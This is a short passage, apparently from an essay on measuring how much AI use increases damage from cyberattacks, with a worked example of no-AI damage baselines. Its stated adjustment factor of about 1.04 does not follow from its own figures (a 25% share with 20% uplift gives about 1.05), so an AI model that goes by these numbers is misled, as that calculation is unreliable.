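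All these signs are better evidence of how many attackers use AI than of how much it helps them. To estimate how much it helps, an analyst needs experiments or comparisons between similar attacks. If 25% of damage came from attackers who use AI, and their attacks caused 20% more damage than they would have without it, the no-AI baseline would be present damage divided by about 1.04. Present damage of $500 billion would then imply a baseline of $480 billion. With an overall uplift of 30%, the baseline would be $385 billion. The gap between these baselines is modest compared with the uncertainty in the $500 billion itself, but the added harm would be $115 billion instead of $20 billion.
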